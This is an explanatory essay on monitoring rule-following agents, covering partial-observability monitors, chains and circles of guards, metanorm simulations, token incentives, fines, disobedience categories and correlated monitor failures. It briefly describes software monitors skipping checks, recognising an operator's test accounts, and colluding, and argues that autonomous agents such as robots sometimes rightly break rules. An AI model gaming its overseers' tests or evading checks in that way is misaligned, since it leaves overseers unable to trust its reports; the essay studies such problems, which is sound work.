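Some monitors miss violations because they can't see them. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) presents a software monitor that infers actions it didn't observe. In the paper's example, three robots move between offices and must not enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

At the start, the first robot is in office A, the second in D and the third in E. The cameras then show the first robot leaving A but don't show what the others do. A moment later, a camera shows the third robot leaving A. It must have moved there from E while A was occupied, which broke the rule. Criado and Such call this an identified violation. The corridors from D lead only to A and E, both of which were occupied, so the second robot must have broken the rule whichever way it went. This is a discovered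 violation, because the monitor can infer that the robot broke the rule but not which office it entered.

Criado and Such used simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots to compare this approach with a monitor that counts only what it sees.

| Corridors with cameras | Detected by observation alone | Identified with inference | Also discovered with inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
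| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

These results come from a faster, approximate method, because an exhaustive search through every combination of possible moves takes too long in large buildings. Both methods aim to report a violation only when the known facts leave no innocent explanation, which is an important safeguard if a penalty follows. But they rely on an accurate model of what each agent can do. If the map omitted a corridor from D to an empty office, the monitor could wrongly accuse the second robot.

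In the definitions that Criado and Such use, an observer with partial information can establish that someone did a forbidden act by seeing it once. But to establish that someone failed to do a required act, the observer has to know what everyone did at the time. A monitor that neglects its duty fails to do a required check, so an operator with partial information can't conclude that the monitor skipped a check just because the operator didn't see it.

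The principal may still be able to show that a check did not happen. If the monitor reports that it downloaded a test file from a member whose computer was switched off all week, the report must be false. The principal could similarly use connection records to catch a monitor that falsely claims to have made fifty checks in a minute.

In the camera results, a monitor that faithfully watches every camera but makes no inferences misses 69% of violations when 40% of the corridors have cameras. An operator that penalized it for every miss would mostly be punishing it for the lack of cameras. Planted violations are fair evidence of neglect only if the operator puts them where a diligent monitor could have found them.

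## Where does the chain of monitors end?

So far the operator has planted the violations and repeated the checks itself, but the operator of a large community will want to hand this work to a second-level monitor. That monitor can skip re-checks as easily as the first monitor can skip checks, so it needs a third-level monitor, who needs a fourth, and so on. Hurwicz sees this infinite regress in Juvenal's question about the warders. Nobody has infinitely many guardians, and he adds that even if each guardian watches several others, they may run out of capacity to watch.

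### What a longer chain costs

Adding levels to the chain need not take much extra monitoring capacity. Suppose the file-sharing monitor makes 50 checks a week and has to report how many files each member offers, so that anyone who repeats a check can tell whether the monitor made it. A check costs 3 and the penalty for skipping one is 30, so a second-level monitor can keep the first one working by repeating a tenth of its checks, or 5 a week. At the same rate, a third-level monitor has to repeat only one check every two weeks, and a fourth-level monitor one every twenty weeks. However long the chain gets, the levels above the first make fewer than 6 checks a week in total.

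Nobody penalizes the last monitor in the chain for neglect, so it doesn't check if it cares only about avoiding work and penalties. Each monitor below it then stops checking too, as a monitor does under a lenient operator, and the members stop sharing. Adding another level doesn't help, because nobody penalizes the new top monitor either.

Conversely, if the last monitor has some reason of its own to check, every monitor below it has to work. In a long chain, even a weak reason may be enough. The fourth-level monitor saves an average of only 0.15 a week by neglecting its duty, and a little pride in the job could outweigh that. But the three monitors below it would together save 166.5 a week if it neglected its duty, so they could afford a large bribe.

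### Reasons to watch when nobody is watching

Hurwicz accepts that an endless chain of corrupt guardians is logically possible. He also observes that people follow many rules reasonably well, and he offers several explanations for this.

Some punishments need no guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tires of drivers who leave by an unauthorized exit. He also says some tribes in Washington state used to leave offenders without a boat on an island too far from shore to swim back. Someone must still maintain the device or take the right person to the island. Hurwicz thinks physical methods are perhaps the least important of his answers.

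Hurwicz puts more weight on officials whose ethical standards rule out corruption. He calls them "intervenors" only if they also have the power, money, charisma or status to discourage misconduct by the guardians below them. He thinks intervenors may be rare but do exist, such as judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. In his reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were like this. The file-sharing chain needs only one intervenor, if that person is at the top. But the operator has to identify an intervenor before appointing one, and corrupt candidates have good reason to appear honest.

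Elections can work even without intervenors. Suppose the monitors who enforce a public safety law and their supervisors are all corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Voters whom the law protects have a reason to vote out supervisors who let it go unenforced, which gives supervisors who want to stay in office a reason to make the monitors do their job. The voters act as third-level monitors, and the first-level monitors police the voters.

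Hurwicz assumes that people can vote freely. The voters must also learn about the neglect and want the rule enforced. In the file-sharing community, each member would like to be excused from sharing but wants everyone else to share, so a majority might well elect a strict operator. Elections help less when much of the public would rather break the rule. Hurwicz's example of a rule that a society could not implement is Prohibition, which he says the authorities never effectively enforced.

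Ambition can also end the chain. Hurwicz describes a case in which members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed part of it on to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to the arrest and prosecution of the corrupt members. These officials weren't elected, but the sting advanced their careers and protected them from possible blame for the corruption.

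Hurwicz names neither the agency nor the officials, and he infers their motives from what they gained. His explanation also assumes that somebody rewarded the officials more for exposing the bribes than the agency would have paid them to keep quiet. If their promotions had depended on people who were taking a share, they would have ignored the bribes out of the same ambition.

### Three guards in a circle

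Hurwicz also considers a chain that loops back on itself. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched. Hurwicz says this works if being watched is enough to make a guard behave truthfully.

That condition leaves out whether the guards will bother to watch. Suppose it costs a guard 3 to watch a colleague, and a guard who neglects this loses 30 if the guard assigned to watch it notices and reports the neglect. Each guard then faces these payoffs:

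| | The guard's own watcher is watching | The guard's own watcher is not watching |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches its colleague | −3 | −3 |
| Guard doesn't watch | −30 | 0 |

If all three guards watch, none of them wants to stop, because a guard who stopped would lose 30 instead of 3. But if none of them watches, none wants to start, because a guard who started would lose 3 and avoid no penalty. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the guards prefer the second because each of them saves 3. Unlike a monitor who takes a bribe, they have nothing to fear from one another as long as they all expect the agreement not to watch to last.

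The circle removes the regress, since no guard is last. A guard does better by watching if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that its own watcher is watching, because watching costs 3, a tenth of the penalty of 30. Even fairly sceptical guards will therefore keep working. If watching cost 20 instead, they would need to be at least two-thirds sure.

A single intervenor is also enough to keep every guard in the circle watching. If guard 2 watches regardless of what the others do, guard 1 has to watch guard 3, and guard 3 therefore has to watch guard 2. Any of the three can be the intervenor, whereas in a chain it has to be the guard at the top.

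### Why expectations matter

Myerson builds a general theory of institutions around this kind of situation. For example, two chess players can each grab the other's king at any moment, but are deterred by the damage to their reputations outside the game. Myerson proposes that rules are enforceable if each player does best by following them when the others are expected to do the same. Hurwicz's strong version of enforcement requires that following the rules be the better choice whatever the others do.

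The circle of guards meets Myerson's condition but not the strong version, since watching is wasted effort when nobody else watches. A custom of never watching also meets Myerson's condition, so the same guards can sustain either practice, with the effort of watching and the penalties unchanged.

Myerson thinks national constitutions have this structure. Anyone could write a different constitution and start acting on it, but people who accept the existing one would punish this as treason. Which acts count as treason depends on which constitution people expect one another to accept. Myerson uses Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point to explain how they settle on one. A focal point is a solution that people choose because culture or tradition makes it stand out and they expect others to choose it too.

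Basu likewise traces the force of ordinary laws to people's beliefs. His book *The Republic of Beliefs* treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as self-interested players too, so a law also works by changing what officials expect. This explains how a written duty can affect the three guards even if it changes none of their payoffs. If the operator announces that they must watch one another, and each thinks there is a fair chance the others will take this seriously, they will all watch. They will probably ignore the announcement if they have ignored every earlier one.

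The theory is better at explaining why a practice lasts than at predicting which practice a community will adopt. Myerson accepts this limit because, he argues, a model with only one possible outcome could not account for culture and tradition, which matter in real institutions. A principal who copies another community's rulebook may therefore not get the same results.

### Who judges the guards?

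The circle also needs someone to impose the penalty of 30. If guard 3 accuses guard 2 of failing to watch guard 1, whoever decides the case must also know something about guard 1. Myerson concludes that monitors in a circle have to judge one another collectively. The members of a ruling group keep informed about one another through meetings or gossip, and they together hear the evidence against any member. If they punish an innocent member, they may lose trust in one another and start abusing their individual powers, and their wish to avoid this makes each member safer.

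Myerson applies the same idea to a ruler who supervises a governor. The ruler can't see whether the governor is corrupt, but can see crises in the province, which corruption makes more frequent. Suppose corruption brings the governor 6 a year and raises the average number of crises from one a year to three. Each crisis must then reduce the governor's future rewards by 3 to make corruption unprofitable. A governor with too little left to lose would rebel rather than accept another loss, so after a crisis the ruler calls that governor to court and either dismisses or reinstates them at random.

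The ruler can resell the governor's post and so, like any principal in that position, would always rather dismiss the governor. Other high officials therefore have to witness the trial. If they see the ruler cheat one governor, they stop trusting the ruler's promises to them and have a reason to misbehave or rebel. In this way, the ruler and the high officials supervise each other.

This arrangement requires a group small enough to hear a case together, whose members believe that an injustice to one of them threatens them all. Myerson suggests this is why family relationships, old school ties and personal loyalty have so often held powerful groups together. He also assumes that a group whose members can't cooperate will lose power to its rivals, so the argument is weaker for a ruler without rivals. A file-sharing operator could apply part of this idea by showing all its monitors the evidence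 whenever it dismisses one of them.

### Punishing those who don't punish

A community can also make every member a monitor. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated a community with a "metanorm", a norm of punishing those who fail to punish offenders. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt his simulation and ran it for much longer.

The simulation has 20 agents. When an agent breaks the rule, it gains 3 and each of the others loses 1. The chance that any other agent sees this varies randomly each time. An agent that sees a violation can punish the offender, in which case the punisher loses 2 and the offender loses 9. Each agent has a level of boldness, which is the highest risk of being seen that it will accept, and a level of vengefulness, which is how likely it is to punish. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies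 of themselves and the least successful leave none. Small random changes in the copies introduce new levels of both traits.

Without the metanorm, agents lose points by punishing, so vengefulness falls, boldness rises, and the rule usually collapses. With the metanorm, any agent that notices another letting an offender go may punish it. As before, the punisher loses 2 points and the punished agent loses 9. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations each, and the agents came to keep the rule in all five runs.

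Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the agents were almost always keeping the rule, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run the rule usually collapsed. When boldness is very low, agents break the rule only when they are very unlikely to be seen. An agent that happens to see such a violation is also unlikely to be seen ignoring it, so it can avoid the loss it would take from punishing, with little risk of being punished itself. Vengefulness then declines until breaking the rule is worthwhile again.

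This is much like the file-sharing monitor that stops checking when everyone shares. It may also explain why, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from breaking the rule from 3 to 10, the agents surprisingly kept the rule in almost all runs. The larger gain led agents to take slightly greater risks, so others saw more violations and were more likely to notice when someone failed to punish one. These violations kept the punishers punishing, as planted violations keep a monitor checking.

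Axelrod's result also depends on very heavy penalties. In a single round, an agent can gain 3 points by breaking the rule, lose up to 171 when punished for it, and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo cut to a tenth both what an agent loses by punishing a non-punisher and what the non-punisher loses, and the rule collapsed quickly. They consider the smaller figures more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but seldom grumble at those who didn't complain. The rule also collapsed quickly when they changed the reproduction method to repeatedly picking two agents at random and copying the more successful one.

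Axelrod also assumes that an agent's vengefulness determines how readily it punishes both offenders and those who fail to punish them. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the rule could last without this link, since agents could then obey the rule and leave others to enforce it. But *The evolution of metanorms*, which also replicated and extended Axelrod's model, generally supported his results and found that the link was not required.

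A community may not need a rule to last for a million generations. Galan and Izquierdo point out that a generation in the model has no fixed length in real time. If a generation is a week, Axelrod's 100 generations last about two years, which might be long enough for a temporary project. But a principal that wants a permanent rule should not rely on a metanorm alone.

### Paying members to check one another

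Axelrod's agents gain nothing from punishing others except safety from punishment themselves. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes rewarding members for finding violations. It considers open systems, where an offender can escape a fine by rejoining under a new name. Members want to post on a website that forbids certain material, such as copyrighted images. A member pays one token per post and can earn tokens by checking other members' posts before they appear.

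Suppose first that members break the rules only by accident, in a fifth of their posts. A member who checks a post and finds a violation receives 5 tokens, and one who finds nothing receives none. A check therefore earns one token on average, which is enough to make one post. In general, if a fraction b of posts break the rules, the reward for finding a violation is 1/b tokens.

Tokens are valuable only as payment for posts. A successful post is worth 1 to its author, and a check costs less than 1. If a check costs 0.3, five checks cost 1.5 and earn an average of 5 tokens. Those tokens pay for five posts, of which an average of four pass their checks, so the member gains 4. Because the benefit comes after the cost, the scheme works only for members who are patient enough. Members also stop volunteering to check once they have enough tokens for the near future.

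Suppose every member volunteers to check posts whenever they have fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that, if members are sufficiently patient and numerous, k can be chosen so that no member can gain more than a negligible amount by doing anything else. Every post is then checked by a member, and no bad post appears.

The supply of tokens has to stay steady, because members with too many don't need to volunteer and members with too few can't afford to post. Alechina and colleagues therefore don't let the system create or destroy tokens. An author pays a randomly chosen member, and another randomly chosen member pays whoever finds a violation. New members start with no tokens, so nobody gains by spending their tokens, leaving and rejoining under a new name.

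#### Why these monitors need no monitor

The scheme assumes that a member who finds a violation can provide evidence that others can verify in almost no time. A false report then earns nothing, and a member who skips the check or hides a violation gives up the reward. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, conclude that nobody has to monitor the monitors, and they cite Hurwicz's lecture as an example of work on that problem. Someone still has to look at the evidence, but this is so quick that there is little to gain by neglecting it.

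The argument covers dishonesty within the token system. It doesn't rule out an author offering the monitor money to approve a bad post. Choosing the monitor at random makes such a deal harder to arrange in advance, but a large enough bribe could still be worth more to the monitor than the tokens.

Alechina and colleagues also assume that a check always reveals a violation if there is one, and that everyone agrees on what counts as a violation. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, they consider communities such as Wikipedia, where members may legitimately disagree about borderline cases. For these communities, they combine tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward people based on how their reports compare with other people's.

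#### Deliberate violations

If members break the rules on purpose, no equilibrium is free of violations, because once nobody posts anything bad, nobody earns anything by checking. The same reasoning applies in the inspection game.

The designer can instead choose a small rate of violations to tolerate. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth 2 if it appears. If the system has members check half of all posts, a bad post is worth 1 on average, so authors gain nothing by choosing one kind over the other. If the designer tolerates one bad post in twenty, a member who finds one receives 20 tokens, so a check again earns one token on average.

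To keep violations near the target, the system announces that the rate of checking will depend on how many posts have been bad so far. Let β be that fraction, β* the target and κ the value of a bad post that appears. The system has posts checked with probability

1 − β*/(βκ).

In the example, if bad posts rise to 10%, the system has 75% of posts checked, and members no longer benefit from breaking the rules. If bad posts fall to 4%, it has only 37.5% checked, and members do better by breaking the rules than by keeping them. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that, perversely, the system has to encourage some violations so that members keep looking for them. At the target rate, half of the bad posts go unchecked, so one in forty posts on the website breaks the rules.

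#### What the simulations tested

The proofs apply to very large systems, so Alechina and colleagues used simulations to see whether smaller ones behave similarly. They gave the agents an average of two tokens each, had them volunteer whenever they held fewer than five, and made a fifth of all posts bad. They then measured how much the share of agents holding each number of tokens differed from the theory's prediction.

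With 1,000 agents, the distance stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 agents, it was about ten times larger but stayed below 0.05, which they think may be tolerable in practice. When they tried an extreme start, with every agent holding either no tokens or nine, the distribution came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent.

In another version, five agents each paid one token for a discovered violation, instead of one agent paying all five. This changed the distribution more than Alechina and colleagues expected and left more agents without tokens, but the system settled at least as quickly.

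The agents in these simulations follow the volunteering rule automatically, so the simulations don't test whether members would choose to follow it. The results are good evidence that tokens will circulate as the theory predicts if members do follow it.

#### The equilibrium with no checks

Like the circle of guards, the token system has an equilibrium in which nobody checks anything. If nobody volunteers, everyone's posts appear unchecked and no member gains by being the first to volunteer. Alechina and colleagues suggest avoiding this by publishing the equilibrium in which members do check and asking members to follow it. If enough members follow it, no member gains by doing otherwise. The published instructions act as a focal point, much like the laws in Basu's theory. Another option is a threat to shut the system down if nobody checks.

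A group of members could agree to approve one another's bad posts. If 101 members of a 1,000-member community do this, a randomly chosen monitor for one of their posts has about a 10% chance of belonging to the group. If three monitors have to approve each post, the chance that all three belong to the group falls to about one in a thousand, but the community needs three checks per post instead of one.

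The mechanism works only for rules that forbid single actions. The file-sharing operator could use it against members who label files of noise as films, because anyone can play the files and hear what they contain. It would be less useful for enforcing the rule that members must share, since a member who doesn't share leaves no file for others to examine.

Alechina and colleagues also show how members can run the system without a central operator. Every member keeps a record of how many tokens everyone has, and if two records disagree, the system stops. Nobody can gain tokens by falsifying a record, but a member who wants to stop the system can do so by lying about one. Established methods for reaching agreement among computers can prevent this if fewer than a third of the members are malicious, or regardless of how many are malicious if cryptographic signatures are available.

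## What if penalties do not move some monitors?

Penalties, wages and tokens work by giving a monitor something to lose or gain. Boella and van der Torre call an agent selfish if it keeps a rule only because of the consequences, and respectful if it keeps the rule out of duty. A selfish monitor stops working when it learns that the operator is lenient, while a respectful one keeps fining members who don't share, so members who know the monitor is respectful will share.

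The duty moves the respectful monitor and the penalty moves the selfish one, but the scheme is much less reliable for a monitor that wants the violation to happen. Suppose a file-sharing monitor thinks the sharing rule is unjust, and letting an offender go is worth 50 to it. If the operator exposes one such case in ten, the penalty has to be at least 500 to change the monitor's mind. If the monitor also wants to be punished, perhaps for the publicity, a larger penalty makes neglect more attractive to it.

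Other monitors have little to lose, which limits the penalty the operator can impose. Better detection can make up for a small penalty, but it makes no difference to a monitor with nothing to lose.

Boella and van der Torre's six-part definition of an obligation requires the agent to want to avoid the sanction, so a monitor that doesn't mind the penalty has no obligation. Its operator would surely say that it had a duty and broke it. The definition works better as an account of the obligations that can motivate a selfish agent.

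Some agents also break rules without choosing to. A penalty can't motivate a monitor that doesn't know it has a duty, for example. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) describes how a failed message can leave some agents unaware of the rules.

### Why fear is a second-best motive

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that a norm works in a "sub-ideal" way when people obey it only to avoid sanctions. A norm requires people not only to comply, but to do so because they recognize the authority behind it. In his example, a pregnant woman on a bus claims a seat as her right. If the passenger in the seat gets off at his stop, or gives it up out of pity or for two dollars, she can sit down, but he hasn't acknowledged her right.

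Castelfranchi finds it paradoxical that people punish others to teach them to obey for some reason other than avoiding punishment. He thinks a punishment is mainly a message that others saw the act and condemn it, and that the offender's loss matters less.

Most principals can't see every check their monitors make, so they may have reason to care why monitors make them. Castelfranchi gives practical reasons to prefer monitors with a conscience. People can hardly hide a violation from themselves, so self-reproach is more certain than any fine, and it spares society much of the surveillance it would otherwise need. A selfish monitor that learns to recognize the operator's test accounts will skip the other checks, while a respectful one will still make them. People who have accepted a norm also tend to watch whether others keep it, without anyone appointing or paying them.

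These are theoretical arguments, and Castelfranchi doesn't measure how often conscience works this well. His ideal of obedience also has a drawback for monitors. He describes a child who brushes his teeth to please his mother, knowing nothing about tooth decay. He thinks citizens often obey governments in the same way, without understanding what a rule is for. That may be good enough for a member who only has to share files, but a monitor has to decide whether a single damaged file counts as sharing, and it will decide badly if it doesn't know the rule's purpose.

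### A fine for late parents

If some monitors already work from a sense of duty, a penalty might weaken it. The best-known evidence for this worry is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late, and dropped it after twelve weeks. The other four never had a fine.

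Late arrivals rose at the six centres, settled at almost twice their earlier level, and did not fall when the fine ended. The fine was small, at 10 shekels. That would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting, which cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents didn't know what a centre would do if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. The other is that parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. Both explanations fit the lack of improvement after the fine ended, because parents would still know that the consequences were mild and might still see the teacher's time as a service.

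The study can't show whether the same parents came late more often or punctual parents started coming late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) explain in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* that they originally had only weekly averages for each centre.

Later results are mixed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues turned the day-care study into a survey about imagined situations, and added one about taxes. They found that fines made people say they would comply more, with very little sign that the fines displaced social motives. People returned to their original answers once the fines ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than a count of late parents, but they are a reason not to expect the Haifa result everywhere.

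*Fee vs Fine* describes an experiment in which people could take money and then pay a penalty. The penalty had no significant effect on the total taken, because some people took more and others stopped taking any. A penalty can therefore have little effect on the average even when it changes how people behave. A fee of the same size, which people had to pay in advance, reduced the total.

The Haifa parents paid for a service, and the teacher could see who was late. An appointed monitor is paid, can lose its post, and can often hide its neglect. Dismissal would be hard to mistake for a price, but a small fine for each skipped check is much more like the day-care fine.

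Suppose a conscientious file-sharing monitor makes all its checks even though there is no penalty for skipping them. The operator then introduces a penalty of 20 and catches one skipped check in ten, so skipping a check brings an average penalty of 2 and saves 3. If the monitor sees the penalty as a price, it will stop checking. A penalty of more than 30 would keep it checking either way. If the Haifa result carries over to monitors, an operator should either trust its conscientious monitors without a penalty or set a penalty large enough to make a selfish monitor do its checks.

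### Asking why a monitor disobeyed

A fixed penalty is the same for every monitor that neglects a duty, whatever its reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that institutions should find out those reasons. They call intentional violations "disobedience" and distinguish four kinds.

| Kind | How the agent behaves | How the institution should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | Hides the violation and hopes to escape the sanction | Impose the sanction and look for gaps in monitoring |
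| Justified exception | Gives a justification and expects no sanction | Waive or reduce the sanction, but record the violation |
| Civil disobedience | Breaks the rule openly, explains why it should change and accepts the sanction | Impose the sanction and consider the case for changing the rule |
| Trolling | Breaks the rule openly, gives no reason and wants the sanction | Impose the sanction, ignore the case when reforming rules and review the sanctions |

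A driverless taxi that speeds along an empty road to save time is directly disobedient, but it has a justification if its passenger is having a medical emergency. In the example of civil disobedience, a social media platform bans all images of female nipples, and activists post them anyway to teach people how to check for breast cancer and to make breastfeeding more acceptable. The activists accept that the platform will ban them for it. The troll is a car that always exceeds the speed limit because its owner wants to show everyone they can afford the fines.

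A monitor that lets an offender off could belong to any of these groups. It might be saving itself trouble, or it might know that a flood cut the offender's connection. It might also announce that it won't fine members with slow connections until the operator changes the rule, and accept the penalty for refusing.

To classify a violation, the institution first establishes that an agent broke a rule that applied to it. It then checks any justification against the evidence and decides whether it excuses the agent from the sanction. If not, the institution considers whether the violation was an accident. It classes a violation as civil disobedience only if the agent publicly declared it a protest and is ready to accept the sanction, and as trolling only if there are positive signs such as boasting. It treats everything else as direct disobedience, so a monitor gains nothing from an excuse it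 can't support.

This default is a sensible safeguard, but a selfish monitor could gain more by faking some categories than others. A false justification would let the file-sharing monitor escape its whole penalty, so the operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the monitor. Because protesters are sanctioned too, a monitor can't reduce its penalty by faking a protest, and the operator can listen to protests more readily than to justifications.

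Slavkovik and colleagues didn't test their procedure on a working system, and they assume that the institution never misjudges a case. In practice, another monitor sorts the cases and might accept weak justifications from friends. The procedure also gives trolls the sanction they want, at least until the institution changes it. Taking the speeding car off the road would probably work better than another fine.

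### When one violation is too many

These categories would be unnecessary if the principal could make violations impossible. Slavkovik and colleagues warn against the temptation to do this whenever an activity moves online, where restricting what people can do is much easier. They argue that designers can list every situation in advance only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, acting responsibly sometimes means breaking a rule. For example, a robot guide dog should normally obey its user, but not when told to cross in front of a car running a red light. Making violations impossible can also infringe people's rights, and it prevents the protests that would have shown that the rule was bad.

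The argument is strongest when a violation does limited harm and the principal can learn from it. It is weaker when a single violation would be a disaster, because a penalty comes afterwards and does not repair the damage. Suppose each of the community's 20 monitors can delete every member's files, and each has a 1% chance of being someone no penalty would deter. The chance that there is at least one such monitor is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

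The operator should take away the power to delete files, or require several monitors to approve a deletion, instead of relying on penalties. This will occasionally block a justified deletion, such as an urgent one to stop a virus, but that harm is small compared with losing everything. The operator can still let the monitors decide whom to fine, since it can refund a mistaken fine.

Requiring approval can't make a monitor pay attention, but the operator can choose what happens when the monitor does nothing. If new files stay hidden until a monitor approves them, an idle monitor causes delays instead of letting bad files through. But a monitor that approves everything without looking still lets bad files through.

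### Which monitors have to comply?

A principal that can't make every monitor comply can try to design a system that works even if some don't. Ågotnes and colleagues take this approach partly because violations are hard to detect and penalties are hard to impose across borders. They model a system as a set of states and the steps that particular agents can take between them. A normative system forbids some of these steps. An agent's forbidden steps are removed from the model only if it complies. The designer then checks whether the system's goal is met.

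A group of agents is sufficient if the goal is met whenever they all comply, whatever the others do. A group is necessary if the goal can't be met unless they all comply. For example, four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Ann needs the printer and a PC, Ben needs the printer and a scanner, Cara needs a scanner and a PC, and Dev needs only a scanner. (The names are added for readability.) The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must release it all at their next turn. The goal is for everyone to repeatedly get what they need.

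Ann and Ben are both necessary, because either of them could keep the only printer forever. Together they aren't sufficient, because Cara and Dev could keep both scanners and leave Ben without one. Adding either Cara or Dev makes the group sufficient.

Ågotnes and colleagues also define a system's resilience, which is the largest number of agents that can disobey, whoever they are, without defeating the goal. Here the resilience is zero, because Ann alone can defeat the goal. If Ann leaves the conference, any two of the remaining three are enough to achieve it, so the resilience rises to one.

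Counting how many agents comply can be misleading when they have different jobs. Suppose five policemen report offenders and one judge rules on the reports. One diligent policeman may be enough if the judge complies, but if the judge neglects the job, nobody pays a fine even if all five policemen comply. For such cases, Ågotnes and colleagues use a logical formula to describe which groups succeed. In their example, a machine won't overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works.

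#### How hard it is to find out

Ten monitors can form 1,024 different groups of compliers, and 30 can form more than a billion. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a group is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, which is time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size. Computing the resilience is similarly hard.

Part of the difficulty is that more compliance can sometimes defeat a goal. Suppose the operator wants new members to be able to join within a day. This might be possible if one monitor examines each applicant, but not if all ten insist on it.

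The problem is much easier when the goal concerns everything that could happen, such as "no bad file ever appears". Extra compliance then never hurts, so the operator can test a group in polynomial time by assuming that only its members comply. To check that every group of eight from its ten monitors is enough, the operator has to test only 45 groups. But checking every group of 20 from 40 monitors one by one would take about 138 billion tests.

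An operator might instead know that three of its monitors are respectful, and want a rulebook that works even if only those three comply. Under standard assumptions about computation, deciding whether such a rulebook exists is harder still, because the operator has to search through possible rulebooks as well as groups of monitors.

"Robust" can also describe rules that work well when everyone obeys. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of its expected reward each agent is sure to keep if all agents follow a set of rules. In its example, two agents start at opposite corners of a grid of four squares and have to change places. They arrive safely if both move only clockwise, as the rules require. But they can collide if one goes the other way, so these rules have no resilience in Ågotnes and colleagues'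 sense.

### Monitors who fail together

Resilience measures how many failures a system can survive, but not how likely those failures are. Suppose three monitors check every member of the file-sharing community, and each misses 30% of offenders. If their failures are independent, all three miss a given offender only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that something makes all three fail together 20% of the time, and that each fails independently 12.5% of the rest of the time. Each monitor still fails 30% of the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all three fail is

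0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202,

or about 20%, which is more than seven times as high. Adding more monitors with the same weakness can never bring it below 20%.

The operator also has to decide how many monitors must agree before it fines a member. In the last column of the table below, each monitor wrongly accuses an innocent member 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Reports needed for a fine | Offender escapes, independent failures | Offender escapes, shared cause | Innocent member fined |
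|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.7% | 20.2% | 14.3% |
| Two | 21.6% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Three | 65.7% | 46.4% | 0.01% |

Acting on a single report catches the most offenders but punishes many innocent members. Requiring two reports nearly eliminates wrongful fines, and the shared cause then barely changes how many offenders escape. The shared cause matters most to an operator that relies on at least one of its monitors noticing an offender.

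The operator can't detect a shared cause from each monitor's record alone, since every monitor fails 30% of the time in both cases. It has to look at how often the monitors fail on the same member. If it plants 100 violations and has all three monitors check each one, about 3 should get past all three monitors if their failures are independent, and about 20 if they have the shared cause.

A shared cause could be a fault in software that all three monitors use, or an offender rich enough to bribe them all. It could also be the operator's leniency, if all three monitors are selfish.

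This is a reason to appoint monitors with different motives. Suppose the shared cause is leniency, and the operator replaces one of the selfish monitors with a respectful one that also misses 30% of offenders, but for unrelated reasons. The two remaining selfish monitors fail together 21.25% of the time, but the new one keeps checking when they stop, so all three fail together only 0.3 × 0.2125, or about 6.4%, of the time.

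## What happened when human monitors were themselves monitored?

The file-sharing operator's costs and penalties are invented, but economists have tested similar arrangements on real officials. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers re-checked pollution auditors' work and changed how the auditors were paid. In Rajasthan, another Indian state, an experiment relied on health officials to punish absent nurses. An experiment in Indonesia compared government auditors with villagers as monitors of road building.

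### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit team visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends its report to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant in this experiment chose and paid a private firm to do its audit.

These auditors already had formal duties and penalties. They had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

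They worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants joined the new system for two years, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
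- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

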